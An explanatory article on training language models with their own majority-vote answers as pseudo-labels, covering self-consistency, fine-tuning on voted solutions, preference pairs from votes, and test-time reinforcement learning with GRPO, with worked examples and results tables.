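# Training language models on their own majority answers, without ground truth

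## What is a majority-vote pseudo-label?

A majority-vote pseudo-label is the answer a language model gives most often over many attempts at a question, used in training as if it were known to be correct. The attempts can differ because a language model is a program that continues text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece partly at random. *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2022) used these labels to choose which of a model's own solutions to train it on. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used them to assign rewards, in a method called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL). Such labels are useful because answer keys are expensive for people to write and check, and new or very difficult questions may have none.

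The approach often raises accuracy on mathematics, which seems odd at first because the model learns only from its own output. It is unclear what success would mean on ethical questions where people disagree.

### Sampling an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. For any text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A sampling program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train these models, obtains the probability of a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. For a text of three tokens $u$, $v$ and $w$ that comes to

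$$p(uvw) = p(u) \cdot p(v \mid u) \cdot p(w \mid uv)$$

where the upright bar means "given". Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers from which the model computes them. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), while at higher temperatures less probable tokens get through more often. One unusual token early on can send everything after it down a different line. A complete answer produced with some randomness is a sample; papers on reinforcement learning also call it a rollout.

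Models do better on problems with several steps when they write out the working first. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) calls this working a chain of thought, meaning a series of intermediate reasoning steps in ordinary language that lead to the answer. In one problem from the paper, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. When the model was given example problems that showed only answers, it answered 27. When the examples showed the working, it wrote out the subtraction and the addition and reached 9.

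When a model writes out its reasoning, each sample is a paragraph of prose. Two such paragraphs are almost never identical, so a program has to extract the final answers and compare those. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) prompt the model to finish with "The answer is" and, for arithmetic, take the first number that follows. Two samples agree when those numbers match, even if the working differs. They then take the most common answer across several chains of reasoning, a method they named self-consistency.

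The vote counts only final answers, and a sample can reach the right one through bad reasoning. This seems to be uncommon on easy problems. Wei and colleagues read 50 samples with correct final answers to school-level word problems and found sound reasoning in all but two. They examined one model from 2022 on one set of problems, so the proportion may not hold for harder mathematics.

Self-consistency also requires a fixed set of possible answers, such as numbers or multiple-choice options. It works for essays only if someone first defines when two essays agree.

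### Two ways to train on the result

Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a collection of example texts. At each position in each text, training makes the token that comes next a little more probable. The model therefore learns to imitate every text in the collection, and texts that the developers leave out have no effect.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates samples and a rule gives each one a numerical reward. The update makes samples with higher rewards more probable and samples with lower rewards less probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback derives the rewards from people's preferences. Lambert describes it as working on the whole response and also showing the model what to avoid, whereas fine-tuning updates the model per token. This contrast also holds for other rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm,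 scores each sample against the other samples for the same question.

When a model is trained on math problems, the reward is usually 1 if its final answer matches the ground truth and 0 otherwise. The ground truth is the correct answer, established independently of the model being trained. Majority-vote training replaces the ground truth with the model's own most common answer. The rest of the training method stays the same.

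### Eight samples of a restaurant bill

In an example from Huang and colleagues, a family orders one appetizer at \$10 and four entrees at \$20 each, then tips 20% of the total. The food costs \$90 and the tip is \$18, so the family spends \$108. The paper shows three model outputs, two ending in 108 and one in 96. Suppose a model produces eight samples instead, with the invented results below.

| Sample | Working | Extracted answer | Reward |
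|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 + 80 = 90; 90 × 1.2 = 108 | 108 | 1 |
| 2 | Leaves out the appetizer: 80 + 16 = 96 | 96 | 0 |
| 3 | 90 + 18 = 108 | 108 | 1 |
| 4 | Leaves out the tip: 10 + 80 = 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 5 | 12 + 96 = 108, adding the tip to each part | 108 | 1 |
| 6 | Tips on the entrees only: 90 + 16 = 106 | 106 | 0 |
| 7 | 90 × 1.2 = 108 | 108 | 1 |
| 8 | 80 + 10 + 18 = 108 | 108 | 1 |

The answer 108 gets five votes, and 96, 90 and 106 get one each, so 108 becomes the pseudo-label. Fine-tuning uses the five solutions that end in 108 as training data and discards the other three. Reinforcement learning gives those five a reward of 1 and the other three a reward of 0. The reward doesn't indicate what went wrong, so sample 4, which only left out the tip, gets the same 0 as sample 2, which left out the appetizer.

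For a question $x$ and samples $y_1, \dots, y_m$, with $\mathrm{ans}(y_i)$ for the answer extracted from sample $i$, the majority answer is

$$\hat a(x) = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = a\}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. The sum counts the votes for a candidate answer $a$, and $\arg\max$ gives the candidate with the most votes. The reward for sample $i$ is $\mathbf{1}\{\mathrm{ans}(y_i) = \hat a(x)\}$. "Majority" is a loose word here, because the winner does not need half of the votes. If eight samples split three, two, one, one and one, the answer with three votes wins.

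The formula does not use the correct answer, so the calculation is the same when the majority is wrong. Suppose five of the eight samples had left out the appetizer and only three had reached 108. The pseudo-label would be 96, so the five wrong samples would earn 1 and the three correct ones would earn 0, the reverse of what an answer key would have given.

This may be rare if errors scatter across different answers. Wang and colleagues hypothesize that correct lines of reasoning, even quite different ones, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. In the table, for example, three mistakes lead to three different wrong totals. The pattern breaks down when many samples make the same mistake.

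Researchers who hold an answer key can measure how far a model is from trouble:

- **pass@1** is the accuracy of a single sample on average. For the restaurant bill it is 5/8 in the original version and 3/8 in the altered one.
- **maj@n** is the accuracy of the majority answer among $n$ samples. On this one question, maj@8 is 100% in the original version and zero in the altered one.
- **Label accuracy** is the share of pseudo-labels, over a whole set of questions, that are correct.
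- **Reward accuracy** is the share of individual rewards that equal what the true answer would have given.

Eight samples also give only a rough estimate of the model's most common answer. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the majority in the samples drawn from the population majority, the answer the model would give most often with unlimited sampling. The difference matters most when the vote is close. When they drew 32 samples from a small mathematics model for each of 83 competition problems, the answers were nearly unanimous on some problems and badly split on others. Drawing more samples makes the observed majority more likely to match the population majority, but it doesn't help when the population majority is wrong. They argue that training without outside supervision cannot, in general,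 detect that error, because a confident wrong majority looks the same as a confident right one.

### Pseudo-labels before language models

The practice comes from semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to use large quantities of easily acquired unlabelled examples (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision*). Lee (2013), in *Pseudo-Label*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. For each unlabelled image, he took the digit the network currently rated most probable and trained on it as if it were the true label. With 100 labelled images, the error rate on new digits fell from 21.89% to 16.15%. Lee gave the pseudo-labels no weight at first and then slowly increased their weight, because too much disturbed the training even on the labelled images.

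The known danger is confirmation bias, which *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes as a network overfitting to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. Training on a wrong prediction raises the network's confidence in it, which makes the mistake harder to correct. On a standard set of small photographs, with 4,000 of them labelled, plain pseudo-labelling had an error rate of 11.40%. Training on blends of two images and their labels, which discourages overconfidence, cut it to 7.16%. With only 500 labels, the error rate was 32.10% even with blending. Arazo and colleagues therefore also included a minimum number of correctly labelled images in every batch, so that the network always received some reliable correction.

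Language-model researchers kept the name "pseudo-label". *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025), for instance, uses it for the winning answer in test-time reinforcement learning. The danger remains too, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates a cycle in which a popular but false answer is rewarded and so takes a larger share of the vote in each round. A vote over many worked solutions has more reasoning behind it than Lee's labels, each of which came from a single prediction about a digit. But Lee and Arazo's group always had some true labels, while pure majority-vote training has none, so it can't use the remedy of adding correct labels to every batch.

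### Whether there is an answer to find

Whether a pseudo-label can be wrong, and whether anybody could find out, depends on the question.

Pseudo-labels are unnecessary where reference answers are plentiful. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes the standard method, in which a verification function compares each response with a reference answer. This works for mathematics and code that a program can easily check, but not for tasks that nobody can verify.

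A correct answer is latent if it exists but the model does not get it in training, either because the experimenters withhold it or because nobody has worked it out yet. The restaurant bill comes to \$108 whether or not anyone writes the figure down. Zuo and colleagues trained models on benchmark questions, mostly from mathematics, without using the answers, then scored them against the answer key. An unsolved problem has no answer key, but a later proof or calculation could still show that the pseudo-label was wrong.

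Sometimes people dispute whether a question has a correct answer at all. One example is whether it is permissible to lie to a dying relative to spare them distress. This moral question is contested, in the sense that informed people disagree about it and no accepted procedure identifies the correct answer. (Many moral questions are not contested in this way; hardly anyone defends torture for amusement.) Some philosophers hold that such questions have correct answers independent of what anyone thinks, others deny it, and those who accept that there are answers disagree about how to find them. Contested moral questions are a hard case for majority-vote training, but the formula treats them like any other question. If a developer restricts the answers to "permissible" and "not permissible" and five of eight samples end in "permissible", that is the pseudo-label, and the other three samples get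 a reward of 0.

Contested moral questions differ from creative writing and open-ended advice, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes as tasks that may admit several valid outcomes. Two readers can agree that two different poems are both good, but people who disagree about the lie usually think the other side is mistaken, so calling both verdicts valid already takes a position in the dispute. Measuring label accuracy on these questions raises the same problem, because a researcher would need an answer key and there is no neutral way to write one.

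## How were majority answers first used as fine-tuning data?

Self-consistency began as a way to answer questions and involved no training. Wang and colleagues tested it on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google language model, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. PaLM solved 56.5% of the test problems with greedy decoding and 74.4% when the majority answer among 40 samples was used.

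One of their examples shows how a vote can correct a mistake made by greedy decoding. Henry rides 60 miles and stops twice, first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The problem asks how far he rode between the stops. The greedy solution subtracts 20 from 60 and gives 40. Two sampled solutions get the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One subtracts both 20 and 15 from 60, and the other places the second stop at mile 45 and then subtracts 20.

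They also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that sample, adjusted for length. This made almost no difference (74.1% with weighting, 74.4% without), because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. Agreement between samples was therefore a better guide to correctness than the probability of a single sample.

Voting takes a lot of computation because the model writes many solutions for each answer. Wang and colleagues suggested using self-consistency to generate fine-tuning data, so that the model would answer more accurately in a single attempt. Huang and colleagues did this later in 2022. They took the gap between PaLM's accuracy with a single solution (56.5%) and with voting (74.4%) as a sign of how much the model could still improve.

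### Fine-tuning PaLM on its own solutions

Huang and colleagues used the training questions from six benchmarks and left out the answers. Their procedure had four steps:

1. PaLM writes 32 solutions to each question at a temperature of 0.7. The prompt contains a few worked examples written by people (eight for GSM8K), so some human reasoning does enter the process.
2. A program takes the vote and keeps every solution that ends in the majority answer.
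3. Each solution it keeps becomes four training texts. Two contain the full reasoning and two contain only the final answer. Within each pair, one text puts example problems before the question and the other does not. The variety keeps the model from overfitting to one style of prompt.
4. PaLM trains on these texts for 10,000 steps. A question can supply up to 128 of them, four for each of its 32 solutions.

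The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training. DROP contains numerical questions about a passage, ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA are multiple-choice tests, and the ANLI sets test whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another.

| Benchmark | Single answer, before | Majority vote, before | Single answer, after | Majority vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
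| GSM8K | 56.5 | 74.4 | 73.5 | 82.1 |
| DROP | 70.6 | 78.2 | 76.2 | 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 85.2 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 86.4 | 90.0 | 93.0 | 94.4 |
| ANLI-A2 | 58.9 | 64.5 | 65.3 | 66.5 |
| ANLI-A3 | 60.6 | 63.4 | 67.3 | 67.9 |

The paper's headline results compare majority-vote accuracy before and after training, which rose from 74.4% to 82.1% on GSM8K. Single-answer accuracy on that benchmark rose more, by 17 points, and almost matched the original model's majority vote. A single answer from the trained model therefore provided most of the original benefit of voting. Voting still improved the trained model's accuracy, and a vote over five of its samples was more accurate than a vote over 32 from the original model.

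Most of the improvement depended on training on the written reasoning as well as the answers. When Huang and colleagues trained on final answers alone, single-answer accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 5 points, to 61.6%, compared with about 17 points when they included the solutions. The pseudo-labels were the same in both cases.

Huang and colleagues also trained one model on all six sets of questions and tested it on benchmarks it had not trained on, and its accuracy rose on all of them. The largest gains, of 8 to 10 points, were on ANLI-A1 and MNLI, which closely resemble the ANLI questions used in training. On the three benchmarks they considered significantly different from the training tasks, the gains were 1.0 to 3.2 points. This is evidence of some general improvement, though much less than the GSM8K result would suggest.

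The method needed a model that was already capable. On UL2, a public model with 20 billion parameters, the majority vote on GSM8K rose only from 6.4% to 7.9%, and a few scores on other benchmarks fell slightly. Huang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the model's size. A more specific reason may be that most of UL2's labels were wrong, since its majority vote was right only about 6% of the time. Small models gained far more from PaLM's solutions than UL2 did from its own. Training on PaLM's solutions raised an 8-billion-parameter version of PaLM from 5.0% to 33.4% on GSM8K.

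### Vote share as a measure of confidence

Step 2 keeps wrong solutions whenever the majority answer is wrong, so the training can only work if those solutions do limited damage. Huang and colleagues checked the majority answers against the answer key for the GSM8K training questions, which the method itself doesn't use. They grouped the questions by vote share, the fraction of the 32 samples that gave the majority answer, and plotted how often that answer was correct. Answers with a higher vote share were correct more often. Huang and colleagues describe vote share as well calibrated, meaning it roughly matches the chance that the answer is correct.

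Each sample that agrees with the majority answer supplies four training texts, so questions with more agreement contribute more data. If 30 of the 32 samples agree, the question contributes 120 texts. If the winning answer has only six votes, it contributes 24. Wrong majorities tended to have fewer votes, so they made up a smaller share of the training texts than of the majority labels. But the plot shows an average, and a mistake that the model makes in 30 samples still supplies 120 texts.

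In *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024) found a similar relation in much smaller models. They measured it with Somers' D, which is 0 when votes and accuracy are unrelated and 1 when they rise together perfectly. With eight samples per question, it was 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.68 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. On GSM8K, it was only 0.39 with two samples, which rarely agree, and 0.89 with sixteen.

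A developer can also use vote share to discard doubtful questions. Prasad and colleagues tried several cut-offs on MATH, starting from a model that solved 14.5% of the test problems. Keeping every question gave them 6,700 training examples, and the trained model reached 15.4%. Requiring at least half the votes left 1,800 examples and raised accuracy to 17.4%. Requiring 70% made the labels cleaner still, but it left only about 700 examples and accuracy fell to 14.8%. A strict filter also tends to remove the problems the model finds hardest, because its samples disagree on them.

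### Training on pairs of answers

Huang's method discards the solutions that lose the vote, but Prasad and colleagues used them as examples of what to avoid. For each question, they sampled eight solutions and picked one with the most common answer and one with the least common answer. If the most common answer had enough votes, they trained the model to prefer the solution that reached it.

In the restaurant example, the chosen solution would be one of the five that reached \$108, picked at random, and the rejected solution one of the three whose answers got a single vote each. Each pair also has a weight, the difference in votes divided by the number of samples $k$:

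$$w(x) = \frac{V(y^+) - V(y^-)}{k}$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen solution, $y^-$ is the rejected one and $V$ counts the votes for a solution's final answer. The restaurant pair has a weight of (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. A pair with seven votes against one would have a weight of 0.75 and affect the model more, while a tie would have a weight of zero.

Training then minimises this loss:

$$-w(x)\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{M_t(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{M_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{M_t(y^-\mid x)}\right)-\frac{\alpha\,w(x)}{|y^+|}\log M_\theta(y^+\mid x)$$

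$M_t$ is the model at the start of the round and $M_\theta$ is the model during training. Each fraction measures how much more or less probable a solution has become since the round began. The function $\sigma$ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term shrinks as the chosen solution becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This term is a weighted version of direct preference optimization, which developers usually apply to people's preferences between two responses. The second term is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen solution, divided by the solution's length $|y^+|$. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms.

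Prasad and colleagues ran two rounds on Llama-3 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, and collected fresh votes from the updated model before the second round. They also had a model write extra problems and used the vote to remove those without a clear answer. For comparison, they ran Huang's method on Llama-3 8B. The table shows single-answer accuracy after two rounds, in per cent. ZebraLogic is a set of logic puzzles about who lives in which house.

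| Benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuning on majority answers | Pairs from votes | Pairs from the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 41.2 | 56.7 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| MATH | 14.5 | 17.0 | 19.7 | 20.3 |
| ZebraLogic | 11.6 | 16.8 | 18.1 | not tested |

Models trained on pairs chosen by vote scored within one percentage point of models trained on pairs chosen with the answer key. Most of the lead over Huang's method seems to come from including a rejected answer. Prasad and colleagues credit the weighted objective, but the weights account for only a small part of the lead. With every weight set to 1, the model still reached 62.6% on GSM8K and 18.7% on MATH.

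Two details make the results a little less impressive. The process did not entirely avoid answer keys, because the researchers used about 800 labelled questions from each mathematics benchmark to choose the vote threshold and which version of the trained model to keep. On ZebraLogic, the trained model beat Llama-3 70B, which is almost nine times larger and scored 17.2%, but it had been trained on the test puzzles, without their solutions. Nearly all of its improvement was on the easy puzzles. On hard ones, its score rose from 0.4% to 2.5%, still below the larger model's 3.6%.

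### Why the gain seemed to have a ceiling

If a model learned to reproduce a fixed set of pseudo-labels perfectly, its accuracy on those questions would equal the accuracy of the labels, which is the first model's maj@n. Without a new vote, the wrong labels remain even if the model later improves.

Zuo and colleagues call the initial model's maj@n an intuitive upper bound and, citing Huang's work, describe it as the limit of earlier self-training. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) also describes the earlier methods as limited by their "offline" training, which uses data fixed before the model starts to learn from it.

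A model that only memorises its majority-vote labels can't be more accurate than the vote. On new questions, a trained model also tends to score below the vote, but there are clear exceptions. In Huang's experiments, a single answer from the trained model was less accurate than the original model's majority vote on GSM8K, DROP and ARC-Challenge, but more accurate on OpenBookQA and both ANLI sets, including by 3.9 points on ANLI-A3.

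The results from Prasad and colleagues are also mixed. After one round of training on fixed labels, their model scored 61.0% on GSM8K with a single answer. That beat the original model's majority vote, which one of their tables lists as 51.8% and another as 58.8%. On MATH, the trained model scored 17.4% after one round, just below the original vote's 18.2%, and 19.7% after a second round with new labels. Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from better answering habits, such as finishing in the required format, because the original model had not been trained to follow instructions. If so, the original vote's score would understate what the model could already do.

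Repeating the vote between rounds soon stopped producing much improvement. On GSM8K, the model's majority vote scored 71.5% after the first round, 71.1% after the second and 70.8% after the third. The accuracy of its single answer still rose in the third round, but only from 63.9% to 64.2%. The samples agreed more often with each round, so voting improved less on a single answer. Agreement also made it harder to find answers to reject, and Prasad and colleagues had to draw eight more samples at a higher temperature to get enough different answers. Huang and colleagues had noticed a similar narrowing in PaLM, whose votes worked best at a temperature of 1.2 after training, compared with 0.7 before.

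Researchers still use preference pairs where exact answers are hard to compare. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds them for translations and summaries by measuring how similar each response is to the others. *RobustFlow* (2025) applies them to workflows, the plans an AI system follows to complete a task, and counts two workflows as the same if their steps have the same structure.

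In 2025, researchers turned to reinforcement learning for mathematics, updating the majority-vote labels as the model changed. Shafayat and colleagues took 16 problems at a time, drew 32 samples for each, rewarded the samples that matched the majority answer and updated the model once. The updated model then produced the votes for the next 16 problems. Zuo and colleagues independently developed a similar method, TTRL, and found that it could raise a model's accuracy above the original model's majority-vote accuracy (maj@n).

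## How does test-time reinforcement learning turn agreement into a reward?

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) trains a model on a test's questions without giving it the answers. Zuo and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab released the method in April 2025. Developers normally train a model on one set of questions and test it on another, but TTRL uses the same questions for both, which is why it is called "test-time".

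### From 64 samples to an update

For each question, the training program goes through these steps:

1. The current model writes 64 samples. The temperature is 0.6 for most models and 1.0 for mathematics models and for models that produce very long reasoning.
2. The program extracts the final answers, takes the vote and gives a reward of 1 to the samples that match the majority answer and 0 to the rest.
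3. The program keeps 32 of the 64 samples, and GRPO uses their rewards to update the model.
4. When the question comes up again, the updated model writes 64 new samples and the program takes a new vote.

Using all 64 samples for the vote makes the label more stable, and training on only half of them reduces the computation needed for each update. The rest is ordinary reinforcement learning. In the published code, the vote replaces the function that computes rewards. Zuo and colleagues also tried two other reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and PRIME, whose training curves stayed close to GRPO's.

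Three of the four benchmarks consist of competition mathematics problems. AIME 2024 has 30 difficult problems for strong high-school students, AMC has 83 easier ones, and MATH-500 has 500 from the MATH collection. Zuo and colleagues trained for 80 episodes on AIME, 30 on AMC and 10 on MATH-500, because small and difficult sets need more repetition. If an episode is one pass through the questions, the model generated 5,120 samples for each AIME problem, or about 154,000 across all 30.

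### The restaurant bill in GRPO

In the restaurant example, five of the eight samples end in the majority answer, \$108, so the rewards are five ones and three zeros. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how far a sample's reward lies above or below the average for its group. Older methods such as PPO train a second model, called a critic, to estimate what reward to expect. GRPO uses the group average instead. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, write the advantage of sample $i$ in a group of $G$ samples as

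$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G) + \delta}$$

where $r_i$ is the sample's reward, std is the standard deviation and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For the restaurant bill, ignoring $\delta$:

- The mean reward is 5/8 = 0.625.
- The standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.625 \times 0.375} = 0.484$.
- Each of the five matching samples gets (1 − 0.625)/0.484 = +0.77.
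- Each of the other three gets (0 − 0.625)/0.484 = −1.29.

*OR Else* (2026) notes that programs use different conventions for the standard deviation. Dividing the sum of the squared differences by seven instead of eight would give +0.72 and −1.21, which changes the size of the update but not its direction.

The size of the majority affects the advantages:

| Matching samples out of 8 | Advantage of each match | Advantage of each other sample |
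|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 5 | +0.77 | −1.29 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none left |

A single sample that disagrees with seven others gets a strongly negative advantage, whether or not it is correct. If five samples had left out the appetizer and reached \$96, each would get an advantage of +0.77, and the three correct samples would each get −1.29.

When all eight samples agree, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the rewards produce no update. The same happens if the vote was so split that none of the 32 samples kept for training contains the winning answer. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, describes a version of GRPO that also penalises a model for drifting from a reference model. That penalty could still change the model after a unanimous vote.

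GRPO then raises the probability of samples with positive advantages and lowers the probability of the others. It limits how far one update can go by maximising

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

averaged over the group. Here $\rho_i$ is the sample's new probability divided by its old one, and "clip" holds that ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, making a matching sample more than 20% likelier brings no further benefit, and neither does making a losing sample more than 20% less likely.

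### Results in 2025

Zuo and colleagues trained each model separately on each benchmark, so each cell below comes from a different training run. The scores are pass@1 in per cent before and after training, averaged over 16 samples per question for most models. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing would give a score of about 25%.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
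|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
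| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | not reported |

The best-known result is for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. Its AIME score more than tripled, a gain equivalent to about eight of the 30 problems. The result seems repeatable for this model. With greedy decoding, the trained model scored 43.3% in the paper, and Zuo and colleagues later reported three more runs at 43.3%, 43.3% and 46.7%. It solved 13 or 14 problems in each run.

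Specialised mathematical knowledge mattered more than model size. Qwen2.5-32B has more than four times as many parameters as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but after training it scored 24.0% on AIME, while the smaller model scored 40.2%. The general-purpose 7B model did almost as well as the 32B one on all three mathematics benchmarks.

Gains on GPQA were much smaller, at most 4.9 points, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B lost 1.4. Llama-3.1-8B improved on every benchmark but gained less on mathematics than the Qwen2.5 models. Mistral-Nemo's fall on AIME is tiny, since 0.8% of 480 samples is only four correct answers. Still, it shows that training on agreement did not help a model that almost never found the right answer, although the same model gained about ten points on MATH-500.

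### Later runs on other models

Other groups have since run TTRL on small Qwen and Llama models. The most systematic test is in the 2026 study of label reliability by Wang and colleagues, who trained five instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, using 32 samples for the vote and eight for the update. They reported accuracy at the end of training, whereas Zuo and colleagues used signs such as the level of agreement to help choose which version of the model to keep.

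TTRL raised accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations, lowered it in four and collapsed in three. On the four competition benchmarks, which included AIME 2025, it raised accuracy in 18 of 20 cases. On GPQA and the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, it did so in only five of ten. Apart from the collapses, the largest drop was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9%.

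The newer Qwen3 models also improved, but the size of the gain depended heavily on how researchers measured the starting point. Bai and colleagues reported that TTRL raised Qwen3-4B from 10.0% to 26.7% on AIME 2024. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, the same model went from 0.0% to 36.4%. Bai and colleagues limited answers to 3,072 tokens, while the other paper limited them to 2,560. A model that reaches the limit before stating its answer gets no credit, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish in time. *Hi-TTRL* (2026) also found that TTRL improved two Qwen3 base models, which have no instruction tuning.

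Some score increases have little to do with the model knowing more. Bai and colleagues reported that Qwen3-1.7B's score on GPQA rose from 13.1% to 22.2%, but random guessing would have scored higher than both. The model was probably failing to give a usable answer to many questions, and training reduced those failures.

Several of the Qwen models in the original paper were base models, so a similar effect may explain some of its largest gains. The table compares Zuo and colleagues' results for the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with Wang and colleagues' results for the instruction-tuned version.

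| Benchmark | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.7 → 15.8 | 11.1 → 19.1 |
| AMC | 28.6 → 48.9 | 46.8 → 53.7 |
| MATH-500 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 73.2 → 77.9 |

On MATH-500, TTRL raised the base version's score by 40 points, to almost exactly where the instruction-tuned version started, while the instruction-tuned version gained less than five points. The two groups used somewhat different settings, but the pattern suggests that much of the base model's improvement came from learning to answer properly, which ordinary instruction tuning also teaches. The base model's solutions also became much shorter during training. The remaining gains of five to eight points are still substantial for a method that uses no answer key, and on AIME both versions gained about the same amount.

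### Beating the first model's vote

Zuo and colleagues tested whether TTRL beats the original model's majority vote by comparing Qwen2.5-Math-7B's maj@64 before training with its average accuracy over 64 samples after training. The trained model did better on every benchmark they tested. On AMC, the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B ended more than 20 points above its initial maj@16.

A model that only memorised the first labels could score no higher than the first vote. To score higher, it has to correctly answer some questions whose first label was wrong, even though the rewards for those questions initially favoured the wrong answer.

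This is possible because the labels are recomputed at each step and all the questions share one set of parameters. Suppose that in the first vote on the restaurant bill, five samples leave out the appetizer and get \$96, while three get \$108. The reward for that question pushes the model towards \$96. But the model may also be learning from other word problems, where its majority answers are right, to include every item in a list. If that has a stronger effect, the next vote could be five to three for \$108. The pseudo-label would then change to \$108, and the correct solution would start to earn the reward.

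The training curves fit this explanation. In the AMC run, average accuracy and maj@16 both rose over time, so the labels were improving along with the model. But Zuo and colleagues did not report a run with frozen labels, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on renewing them. Labels can also get worse. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) followed individual problems through TTRL and found that the models learned to solve some but got worse at others they could solve before.

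The original majority vote may also have been unusually easy to beat. If the AMC run ended near the 48.9% in the main table, the initial maj@16 was below 29%, hardly better than the 28.6% for a single sample. By comparison, voting had raised PaLM's accuracy on GSM8K by about 18 points. When a base model's samples often contain no usable answer, its majority vote is less accurate, and the model can beat that vote by learning to finish its answers, without becoming much better at mathematics.

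To test how much of the original vote a model recovers when it starts out stronger, Wang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC and tracked which problems it solved. The model gradually recovered most of the correct answers from its first majority vote, though it never recovered some of them. It only occasionally solved problems that the first vote had missed. Training therefore mostly taught this model to give, in a single attempt, answers it could already find by voting.

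Voting can still help after training. In *SelectTTRL* (Li, Yue and Gao, 2026), after TTRL, Qwen3-8B scored 40.4% on AIME 2024 with a single sample and 50.0% with a vote among 16. On AIME 2025, voting made almost no difference (23.5% with a single sample and 23.3% with the vote).

### Coming close to training on true labels

In their other main comparison, Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 using the real answer key. They call this "RL (leakage)" because the test answers leak into training, and they treat it as a practical upper limit for TTRL. TTRL's accuracy curve stayed close to that of RL (leakage).

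The result comes from one model on a benchmark where the model's majority answers were often right. By the end of training, a single sample was correct 83.4% of the time. The two methods give the same rewards when the majority answer is correct, so they could differ only on the remaining questions. AIME would have been a harder test because the majority answer there was wrong much more often. TTRL still raised the AIME score considerably, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to what they call a "lucky hit", where a wrong label still gives the correct reward of 0 to wrong answers that don't match it.

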